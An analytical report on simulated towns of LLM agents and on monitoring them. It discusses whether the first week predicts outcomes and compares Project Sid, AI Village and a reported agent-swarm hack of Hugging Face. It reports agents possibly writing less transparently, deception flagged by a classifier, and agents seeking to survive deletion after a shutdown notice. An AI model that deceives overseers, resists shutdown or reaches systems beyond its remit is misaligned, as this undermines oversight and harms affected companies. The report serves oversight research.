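The Grok town again ended on the fourth day. The Bulgarian news report *Нова притеснителна симулация* says its agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate, while every other town lasted more than two weeks. This is the closest to a replication of the first study's results, and it suggests the earlier collapse wasn't just chance. But the same company ran both studies, the model was newer, and the phishing campaign began on the day the town ended.

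The most discussed finding was a change in how the agents wrote. GPT-5.5's agents shortened their messages and dropped much of the grammar, while Gemini's became wordy and full of jargon. Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive, saw this as clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent. But that doesn't easily explain why the two models' writing changed in opposite directions. Each model's habits may instead have grown stronger as its agents kept rereading and imitating earlier messages.

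A simple test would be to show the late messages to a fresh copy of the same model. If the copy could explain them without knowing the town's history, the agents were probably using a terse or florid style. If it couldn't, they might have developed their own conventions, though not necessarily to hide anything. The agents produced 7.86 million words of conversation, which would take one person more than 500 hours to read at 250 words a minute, so such a gradual change is easy to miss.

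### Does the first week decide the outcome?

Akkil and colleagues claim that the first study's outcomes were "essentially fixed" within a week. They noticed this pattern after the runs had ended and based the claim on those same runs. If it held in general, a safety team could stop most runs after seven days, and the operator of a real deployment could step in before serious harm.

Two of the five outcomes need no forecast. The Grok and GPT-5-mini towns were already dead by the end of the first week, so only three towns had a future left to predict. The classifier's raw totals for those towns allow a rough check. Suppose an observer had taken the total after the first seven dates and assumed that violations would continue at the same average rate until the seventeenth:

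| Town | Total after 7 dates | Forecast for 17 dates | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 249 | 605 | 1,018 |
| Mixed | 127 | 308 | 600 |
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 29 |

The forecast ranks the towns correctly, which supports a modest version of the claim. But it is about 40% too low for the Gemini town and almost 50% too low for the mixed one. It also misses all the deception in the Claude town, where the first flags came on the tenth date. According to the company's post, the mixed town's seven deaths had occurred by around 8 April, the eleventh date. If many of them happened close to that date, the town's population after one week would have been a poor guide to how many agents would survive.

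The reported outcomes depend partly on labelling. Akkil and colleagues chose one label for each town after reading about the whole run. They define "collapse" as fewer than half the agents remaining before the 15 days end. The Grok, GPT-5-mini and mixed towns all meet this definition, but they gave the label only to the Grok town. They labelled the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunction without governance", which they define as requiring an intact population. A forecast is hard to score if the scorer can choose between labels afterwards.

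The name of the model may predict a town's outcome as well as a week of data does. Each configuration gave the same broad result every time, so anyone who had seen one Grok town could have forecast the result of another before it started. To show that early observation is useful, a team would have to predict differences between towns that use the same model.

Suppose a model's towns survive about half the time. The team could run ten new towns, write down on day 7 whether it expects each to survive, and let them finish. The chance of getting at least nine right by guessing is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%, so a result that good would be real evidence that the forecasts are better than guesses. Qian (2026) took a similar approach in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, registering two quantitative predictions about small economies of Claude Opus 4.8 agents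 before testing them.

Even a successful test would apply only while conditions stayed the same. In Emergence World 2, the false shutdown notice arrived on day 10, so an observer could not have predicted from the first week that agents would soon be looking for ways to survive deletion. The company also argues that agent societies reach tipping points and then fail suddenly, perhaps too fast for people to monitor and intervene. If that is right, early warning is harder to hope for, because a town could look healthy on day 7 and collapse on day 9.

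### Project Sid and AI Village

Emergence World's towns ran continuously for 15 days (360 hours), 90 times as long as the best-known earlier simulation of this kind, *Project Sid* (2024), which the company Altera ran in Minecraft. Akkil and colleagues report that *Project Sid* lasted four hours, or 12 days of game time.

Altera's researchers recorded the agents' goals, conversations and actions, and used a language model to infer each agent's job from its goals. In the experiment on religion, they made 20 of 500 agents priests of Pastafarianism, an existing parody religion, and tracked its spread by searching conversations for related words. Searching for known words suits a planted idea, as interviewing agents about the Valentine's party did in Smallville, but it wouldn't find a religion that the agents had made up themselves.

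AI Village is closer to real use than either simulation. The nonprofit project AI Digest started it in April 2025 with four agents, each with its own computer and internet access, and a shared group chat. Their first goal was to raise money for charity, and they raised about $2,000. The agents worked for a few hours a day while the public watched, and anyone could replay their messages and computer sessions later, so staff and viewers could notice odd behaviour without deciding beforehand what to measure.

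A project like this runs for many months, but for fewer hours than its dates suggest. At three hours each weekday, it would take 24 weeks to reach the 360 hours of one Emergence World town. The pauses give people time to read the log between sessions. Viewers could write to the agents in the chat, and the staff set the goals, so an analyst has to check whether a person suggested a behaviour before attributing it to the group of agents.

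### The Hugging Face incident

Groups of agents can also cause harm outside planned simulations. Barkley reports that earlier in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's advanced agents inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Whether the proposed measures would detect a swarm attack depends on how the analyst divides the log into events. Suppose 1,000 agents exchange messages on a shared board and 500 of them join an attack. If the analyst counted the attack as one event, it would have 500 participants, 50 times the population of an Emergence World town. But the analyst would first have to identify the attack as a single event. If each message counted as a separate event, most events might have only one participant, and the average number of participants per event could look ordinary.

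If the agents were supposed to work in isolation, it would be enough to count the messages between them, without scoring their novelty or tracing long chains. The expected count would be zero, so even ten messages would justify stopping the run. This method can't be used in a simulated town, where agents have to interact, and it works only if someone checks the log while the agents are still running.

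TerraLingua's analysis starts only after a run has ended. An analysis like this would come too late to stop agents from reaching a real company's systems, but it could still help explain what happened. To judge whether a hack was inadvertent, for example, investigators would need more than the number of agents or messages. They would have to read what the agents wrote to themselves and to one another, which is possible only if the records survive.
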